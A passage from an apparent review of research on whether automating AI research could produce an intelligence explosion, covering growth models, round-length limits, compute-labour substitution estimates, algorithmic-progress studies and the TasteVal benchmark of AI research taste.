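These models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

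Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more work. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. When AI can do a share a of the tasks, and has unlimited compute for them, total research can rise to at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The limit is then about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks, 370 times at 90% and 130,000 times at 99%. The last few tasks matter enormously.

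Progress accelerates in this model only if two kinds of returns are both above 1. The first kind, efficiency returns, corresponds to r in the simpler models. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli estimates the second, capability returns, from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

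Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Two other results are more informative. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

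The capability figure looks too optimistic because it rests on the assumption that 96 benchmark tasks are a fair sample of AI research, although AI does much worse on work whose results are hard to check. The efficiency figure may also be too high because the model leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls a serious limitation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If experiments had grown at that rate and counted as much as staff, total research effort would have grown by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the efficiency returns would drop from 1.07 to about 0.9. This small correction would move the central estimate from slow acceleration to a gradual slowdown.

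Even where AI can do every task, extra AI researchers may get in each other's way. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual law of technological progress wrongly implies that adding researchers always speeds it up. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, for example. AI researchers likewise have to avoid repeating one another's work, share their results and agree on what to try next. Better coordination methods allow more of them to work usefully at once, but someone has to invent those methods too.

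If coordination improves as fast as research labour grows, the usual condition for acceleration, r above 1, still applies. If coordination improves more slowly, an explosion could take longer or fail to happen even with r above 1. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem suggest that very large teams can already work on one question, although nobody knows how much longer 1,000 agents would have taken. Trammell proposes measuring the effect of team size by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

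### Feedback between research sectors

These models all hold the supply of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. In its model, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if, together, these two feedbacks outweigh diminishing returns.

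Two sectors that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.7% and the pace of chip progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip progress by 0.7% and the pace of software progress by 0.4%. If only one sector improves, its growth rate falls over time because its pace rises more slowly than its level. If both improve by 1%, the pace in each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

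Chips probably strengthen the feedback loop a lot. In earlier work, Davidson estimated the returns to research on computing hardware at about 7 over its history, and about 5 for the main type of AI chip between 2006 and 2022, though he and Eth say these figures may be too high. An earlier Forethought paper, which drew on the mathematics behind the new model, put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. It put the chance at about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips.

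In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if AI takes over the other tasks quickly enough. The case for a permanent ceiling on research is weaker in this model because income from better AI can pay for the chips that more experiments need. But this growth depends on factories making new chips as well as on better software. In growth models, each improvement also usually speeds up research immediately. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI plays a pivotal part.

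## How the length of each round limits acceleration

A better training method speeds up AI research only after someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work. This delay limits progress even when there is no shortage of experiments. With unlimited chips, a company could run all its planned trials at once, but it would still have to wait for their results before planning trials that depend on them.

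The ten experiments in the thousand-hypotheses example could all run at once. But if each result determines what to try next, ten month-long experiments take ten months, no matter how many chips the company owns.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models self-improvement as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time. Suppose that each round doubles AI capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months in total, so capability reaches infinity in two years. Ord credits Ray Solomonoff with a similar example from 1985, in which each doubling of computer speed also doubled the speed of the AI researchers working on the next doubling.

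Now suppose that no round can be shorter than one month. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, but every later round takes one month. Capability then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. This growth is extremely fast, but only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, so capability never reaches infinity.

| Shortest possible round | Doublings in the first three years | Doublings per year after that |
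|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 1 |
| 6 months | 5 | 2 |
| 3 months | 8 | 4 |
| 1 month | 17 | 12 |
| 1 week | 59 | 52 |

If every round has a minimum length, bigger gains per round cannot make capability infinite in a finite time. Suppose that each round takes a month, and that capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third and so on. After a year it has grown by a factor of 2⁷⁸, which is still finite. The time per doubling falls towards zero, even though each round still takes a month. Ord therefore warns against using doubling times to predict a singularity.

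If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability from it, Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

The condition on gains is easy to meet. Adding the same amount each round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, because the sum has no upper limit. The condition on time is much harder to meet, since the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), a hundred rounds take about five years and a thousand take about seven and a half. These rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length still grows without limit, so infinitely many of them can't be completed by any date.

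That last example grows faster than any exponential and still has no singularity. The usual growth models leave out this kind of growth. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, the law of idea production makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of efficiency, A^p. If p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power. More generally, if capability A improves at a speed f(A), the time it takes to rise from A₀ to infinity is

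∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

For f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than exponential, but this time is infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number. In models with no delay, only a narrow range of formulas gives this result. With a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, no formula of this kind produces a singularity, and growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes normal. Burtsev also includes a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity, which affects how quickly the feedback appears.

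Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite at every later date. Researchers can't settle the question by measuring the returns to research over a few years either, because the answer depends on whether rounds keep getting shorter after that. Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

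The exception is that some measures can reach infinity after a finite number of rounds. If an AI fails 10% of its tasks, then 5%, then none, the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 20 to infinity, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this measure. A forecast that the time horizon will become infinite would not be a forecast of unlimited intelligence.

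Ord's argument also applies to real companies, even though they don't work in neat rounds. Overlapping training runs reduces the time between releases, but not the generation time. A company could start a three-month run every week and, after the first three months, finish a new model every week. But the researchers who design this week's run can use only the models that are already finished, so an improvement found today still takes three months to reach a trained model that can help with research.

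### Experiments that have to follow one another

Similarly, adding researchers does not shorten the wait for experiments that must run one after another. Suppose a project takes ten researchers 100 days. They spend 20 days waiting for such experiments and 80 days on coding and analysis that they can divide among themselves. With 100 researchers, the 80 days might shrink to 8. The project would then take 28 days, so ten times as many researchers would make it about 3.6 times as fast. However many researchers were added, it would still take at least 20 days.

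Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general formula to science. If AI makes a share f of the work S times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. He calls this simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same. AI could also shorten the waiting, for instance by choosing experiments so well that a project needs fewer of them in a row.

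A company with spare chips can also save time by running experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and each result determines the next experiment. If the company ran each pair of steps together, preparing for both results of the first, it would finish in half the time but run 15 experiments instead of 10. Running five steps at a time would take 62 experiments and a fifth of the time. Running all ten steps at once would take 1,023 experiments, and that number would roughly double with each step added to the project.

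Trammell uses an extreme case to show that researchers can't try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to store, let alone test. Training avoids this search by making a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. More chips can share the work within each adjustment, up to a point, but they can't make these adjustments all at once. Trammell concludes that extra computing power lets researchers run more experiments at the same time, but shortening a single experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

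Growth models already allow for some waste when many researchers work at once. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, includes diminishing returns to parallel labour. But diminishing returns set no maximum speed, so Trammell caps useful research effort at the amount that current methods can divide up and coordinate at any given time. A new parameter describes how quickly better technology raises this cap.

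He distinguishes three cases. The usual results hold if the ceiling keeps up with research effort. If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

A simple version puts numbers on these cases. Let each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiply the ceiling by 2^s. Once the ceiling limits research, progress accelerates only if

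r × s > 1,

where r is the returns to research. With r = 1.5, acceleration is as fast as in the usual model if s is at least 1, and slower if s is between about 0.67 and 1. Growth is steady if s is exactly 2/3 and slows down if s is any lower.

Nobody has a good estimate of s. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than an inability to coordinate them, so past growth provides little evidence about the ceiling. AI might raise the ceiling sharply at first, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

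His argument is strongest against models in which speed comes mainly from the number of AI researchers. It applies less to AI with better judgement, because choosing experiments well can greatly shorten a chain of experiments before it reaches its minimum length.

### The wait for a new model

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson discuss how the time needed to train a new top model could slow the loop of AI improving AI. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, the loop can repeat at most a few times a year.

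Their main answer is that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers find a way to train models 30 times as efficiently. They could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. A 30-fold gain is about 4.9 doublings, and shortening the run uses about 1.6 of them, so roughly a third of the progress goes into saving time instead of improving the model.

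Companies partly choose how long a training run lasts, which makes this answer more plausible. They already weigh the cost of chips against the benefit of finishing early. If models went out of date within weeks, finishing early would be worth much more, and companies would probably accept a less capable model to get it sooner.

Researchers could also avoid a long training run by improving an existing model, for instance with better prompts or a short period of extra training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often improved a model as much as using five times the training compute would have, at least in particular areas. But these techniques allow a smaller range of improvements. Ord doubts that an AI could get very far by repeatedly rewriting the software around its model without changing the model itself. A third possibility is a new kind of AI that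 needs little or no training, but nobody has shown how to build one that could compete with today's models.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would still delay acceleration if training runs became shorter. Davidson guesses that, without retraining, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to returns to research of 1.25 in the simplest model. With retraining, software must double a sixth time to halve the length of training as well, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. But if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so the fastest scenarios slow down the most.

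Davidson also built a toy model in which training still takes 100 days when AI takes over all the research. Under one set of assumptions, the level of software in the model reaches infinity after about 5 months if every improvement takes effect immediately, and after about 16 months if AI has to be retrained. If training takes 30 days at the start, the 16 months falls to about 10. The delay is much larger than the 20% in the simpler estimate because that estimate assumes companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress speeds up. A sudden jump to full automation would leave them with long runs planned for slower progress.

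Both calculations probably understate the delay. Davidson assumes that training runs can keep shrinking, and says that retraining could slow progress much more if companies cannot spread the work over enough chips at once. The toy model retrains a single AI continuously, so new methods start to help before a complete new model is ready. Its progress can reach infinity only if rounds keep getting shorter without limit, which Ord thinks is very unlikely, so the model is more useful as a guide to the early months than to the end date.

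### How much the third premise limits

The third premise of the phase argument is that new instruments and data take calendar time that thinking cannot shorten much. The weakest version is that some minimum time always remains. This is almost certainly true, because every computation takes time, and it is enough to rule out a singularity on ordinary measures of capability. It therefore rules out an intelligence explosion for anyone who uses the term to mean a singularity, as Cunningham and colleagues do. But few researchers expected capability to become infinite anyway, and the minimum might be far below today's generation time.

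A minimum round length would hold AI progress near its present pace only if that minimum were close to the present length of a round. If each round keeps bringing the same proportional gain, cutting its length from three months to one week makes progress about 13 times as fast. If the shorter rounds bring only a third of the gain, measured in doublings, progress is still more than four times as fast. The strong version of the premise therefore depends on how short a useful round can be, which neither Ord's theorem nor Trammell's model can establish.

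The answer probably differs between loops. Ord estimates that a round can take seconds when AI redesigns the software around a model, months when it improves the main stage of training, and decades when it develops a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments, and would wait longer for physical experiments than for those run on computers. The fast loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements if the slower ones make no progress.

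A minimum time per round does not by itself cause the stalls that the phase argument predicts. If every round takes the minimum time, capability grows exponentially when each round multiplies it by the same factor, and linearly when each round adds the same amount. In either case, each new model is better than the last. Progress stalls only if the gains per round shrink, which depends on the second premise, that thinking yields less and less without new observations.

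Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, and becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit on capability. During the second phase, a model with a singularity could fit the data well, because the minimum round length isn't limiting progress yet. In the example with a one-month minimum, capability follows the path to infinity exactly for the first 22.5 of the 24 months.

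Progress can also be very fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast as it would be with people alone, and that speedup never grew, each year would still bring a decade of human-speed progress.

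## Statistical estimates from company and industry data

Economists have tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experiments, and whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. They use records of what AI companies bought and achieved in the years when people did nearly all the research. Because the companies publish few of the figures needed, the estimates rest on assumptions, and in several cases a different but reasonable assumption reverses the result.

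### Wages, chip prices and the elasticity of substitution

When an input becomes more expensive, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses less of it and more of something else. How far it switches depends on how well the other input does the same job. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate the elasticity of substitution between staff and experimental compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs and the constant-elasticity production function holds, then

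ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant.

Here E is experimental compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of computing and σ is the elasticity. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 1 would use ten times as much compute per employee. It would use about three times as much with an elasticity of 0.5, and a hundred times as much with an elasticity of 2.

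Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, a shortage of experiments does not cap the speed of research, and an intelligence explosion requires only that the returns to research be above 1.

They then allowed for the possibility that only large experiments are informative. Researchers would then need trial runs close to the size of the company's largest model, so research compute was measured by how many runs of that size it could support. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model rules out negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

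The same records give opposite answers about whether compute and labour are substitutes, because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing falls by a third in a year when the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment of fixed size costs a third less, but one as big as the largest run costs 2.7 times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If what they were buying was getting cheaper, they were choosing it in place of labour, so the two are substitutes. If its price was rising faster than wages, they were spending more on it because labour could not replace it.

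Neither result is reliable, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of research compute. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The number of large experiments each company could run is therefore constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong.

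The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation for large experiments. Once it cancels, the near-zero estimate depends only on whether, after allowing for their training compute, companies employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. They did not, but growing companies often hire and raise pay at the same time.

The high estimate has a different problem. As computing got cheaper, companies used more compute per employee, but partly because they had learned that bigger models work better and because investors gave them the money. The regression can attribute the whole increase to lower prices. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the equation behind the high estimate were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

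Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks on the high estimate gave between 2.3 and 2.8, but data from 2020 onwards gave 1.5, and another way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1 and the others are above it. With equal weights, the 0.89 estimate implies that unlimited labour could make research at most about 325 times as fast, and other limits would probably matter before that ceiling did. The near-zero estimate never rose above 0.13 in their checks, but the true value could be as high as about 0.7 by the larger of their two measures of random error.

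If the elasticity is below 1, their model allows an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. However, the model leaves out the possibility that better algorithms increase the supply of useful experiments, which was Davidson's strongest reply to the bottleneck objection.

### The share of compute that goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which looks very different from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Epoch AI counts as an experiment any training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for Olmo 3, a family of open models.

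If Epoch AI is right, companies could do little to relieve a shortage of experiments by cutting back on final training, because moving final training's 10% share of compute to experiments would increase experimental compute by only 11%. A company could also use chips that now serve customers, but it would lose the income that pays for new chips.

These shares exclude salaries. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill guessed in 2025 that compute made up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's total research spending, and settled on about two thirds.

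That guess has a large effect on the forecast. At an elasticity of 1, if compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so the effective returns to research fall to a third. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite, become 0.4 to 0.6. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating tenfold within a year and a half.

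Ho and Whitfill also doubt the original estimates. One way to measure research effort is to count papers in each field, but this leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and came largely from computer vision. Another way is to measure one company's inputs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These figures give returns just under 1. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, whose staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so counting those inputs would raise the estimate.

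The measure of output is also poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, so they had to assume that it grew steadily. Averaging hides both bursts and stalls, so data of this kind cannot show whether discoveries come in bursts, as the phase argument claims.

Their last criticism is that forecasters now apply the law of idea production to a workforce that might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Jones designed the law for whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistics, and would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

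### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to the question that divides Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Ho and other researchers had estimated that language model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible.

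The researchers first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the method for adjusting the model's parameters during training, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the usual earlier design, which reads a text one word at a time. All the tested changes together, including the switch of design, made small models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some of the gains overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

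Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained each design at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the compute that developers used for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

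The other improvement that grew with scale was a correction to a rule of thumb. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on bigger models and relatively little on more training text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The two rules perform about equally well at small sizes, but at the 2023 scale the correction gave a 3.7-fold improvement.

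Everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. These two changes therefore account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. The extrapolation is long, from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to models thousands of times larger. But even if the measured difference between the designs' trends is 25% too high or too low, the two changes still account for most of the gains.

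A discovery of this kind can look like years of steady progress. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it, without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of their network for each word. If companies train these models with more compute each year, their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. This apparent progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

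The pattern partly supports the phase argument's first premise. One new design accounts for 72% of the doublings, and researchers mostly made small refinements before and after it. The argument also depends on researchers having had to wait for faster chips before they could invent that design, which the study does not show. The study ends in 2023, before companies made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

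Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best improvements may look modest in small trials, so a company short of compute might never notice them. Their own experiments suggest otherwise for the Transformer, since models with fewer than 30 million parameters were enough to show that it was ahead and that its lead was growing. The Chinchilla correction fits the warning better. The 2020 advice it corrected was wrong partly because researchers had based it on models that were too small.

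Cunningham and colleagues accept that past improvements mostly helped large training runs, and they consider an extreme case. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. In that case, a self-improving AI with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop becoming more capable.

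They reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. Nobody had much reason to look for algorithms that get more and more out of a fixed amount of compute, or for algorithms that would need far more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, people or AI would search for different methods.

Progress towards a fixed target gives this reply some support. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger runs cannot explain this, because the runs that reach the target have been shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 1.5-fold a year at small scales, which would come to 17-fold over the same period. The comparison is loose, because GPT-2 was much bigger than their test models and some of the gain probably came from better training text, which they did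 not test. But it suggests that small runs had more room for improvement than their figure implies.

### The threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues also found a way to avoid estimating the elasticity of substitution. They ask how much a more capable model increases total research effort, whatever mix of thinking and experiments produces the increase. Progress then accelerates by itself if

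r × u × v > 1.

Here r is the returns to research, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes for a model from many benchmarks. The number v is how many points a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency adds.

They set r at 1 and v at 6.5, so making training 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points, and doubling its efficiency adds 4.5. The threshold for u is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15%. If each of those 4.5 points increases research effort by slightly more than 15%, effort doubles when efficiency does. With r at 1, that is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

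To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives 0.56, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

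They describe this as a very rough calculation, and they had to guess or borrow each of its inputs:

- **The growth of algorithmic efficiency.** They used threefold a year, an estimate for the first stage of training based on models up to 2023. Estimates for the whole process of making a model include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.
- **The growth of research effort.** They again used threefold a year, based on total staff, since they had no count of researchers, and on the world's stock of AI chips. They did not know how companies divide their spending among these inputs. They also left out the computing that runs AI researchers, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
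- **The points gained from better algorithms.** The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. It assumes that better algorithms raise the score exactly as extra compute does, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict.
- **The effect of a better model on research.** Nobody has measured this directly. The fourfold figure is what staff reported about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

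Changing one of these inputs can reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year rather than threefold, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% would exceed it.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on what the next point adds. If the gain per point had started at zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and risen steadily, with the same fourfold total, the latest point would have added about 17%, slightly more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so their statement is not separate evidence.

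### How much stronger the loop would have to be

Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, the technology writer Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The model's own inputs imply a factor of only about 1.8.

With r and v unchanged, Naam's range means that AI made research as a whole only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, but they were describing their own work, and research also needs experiments. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed gain for staff and the weight of labour in research effort, at an elasticity of 1. The lower gains, 1.4 and 2 times, are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

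| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Weight of labour | Gain in total research effort | Strength of the loop (1 needed) | Factor by which it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | all | 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | all | 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | one third | 1.6 times | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 1.4 times | all | 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2 times | one third | 1.3 times | 0.09 | 11 |

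Naam's range is therefore reasonable if experiments matter about as much as Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending suggests. The threshold would then be very hard to meet, because each new point on the index would have to make staff almost 60% more productive. But his conclusion depends on r as much as the original calculation does. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, every factor in the last column would be about half as large, and the first would fall below 1. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and calls for better data.

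Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet, but two later analyses contradict this. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would rule out an explosion if the elasticity is below 1. If it is above 1, AI could still supply the extra effort faster than the difficulty grows.

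The other analysis is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Salvaggio reports that METR found progress was about twice as fast as before and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. A company could double its pace like this and still fall short of the threshold.

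## Controlled tests of how much AI learns from each experiment

Company records can't show whether better thinking replaces experiments, because companies added staff, chips and better AI all at once. A controlled test can hold the supply of experiments fixed and change only the researcher, so it is the most direct check on the phase argument's fourth premise, that AI research depends on new observations much as astronomy does. If a better researcher gets the same result from half the trial runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips has in effect doubled its supply of experiments, but if every competent researcher needs about the same number of runs, faster progress will require more chips.

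Several groups published relevant tests between July and October 2026. AI did very well when somebody had already chosen the problem and a way to score it, but badly when it had to decide what was worth finding out.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experimental research taste by giving AI models and human experts the same eight machine-learning problems. Jaffe and Sherburn keep those problems secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an unused one. In that problem, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The languages count equally towards the score, but the pool has about 120 times as much Mandarin as Zulu. The researcher can repeat the Zulu text, filter out spam or reorder the documents. Reasoning helps narrow the choices,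 but nobody could be sure of the best mixture without training some models.

The researcher under test, a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and reports what happened. This coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Experiments run one at a time until the researcher has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The researcher's thinking time doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

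Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, six times on each problem.

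The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the human baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, the model would need about 17 hours to reach the score that took the best expert 40. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

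If anything, the comparison favors the humans, because their baseline is the best of about three attempts, while a model's figure is the average of all its runs. The models also cost much less, with an Opus 5.5 run averaging $282, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

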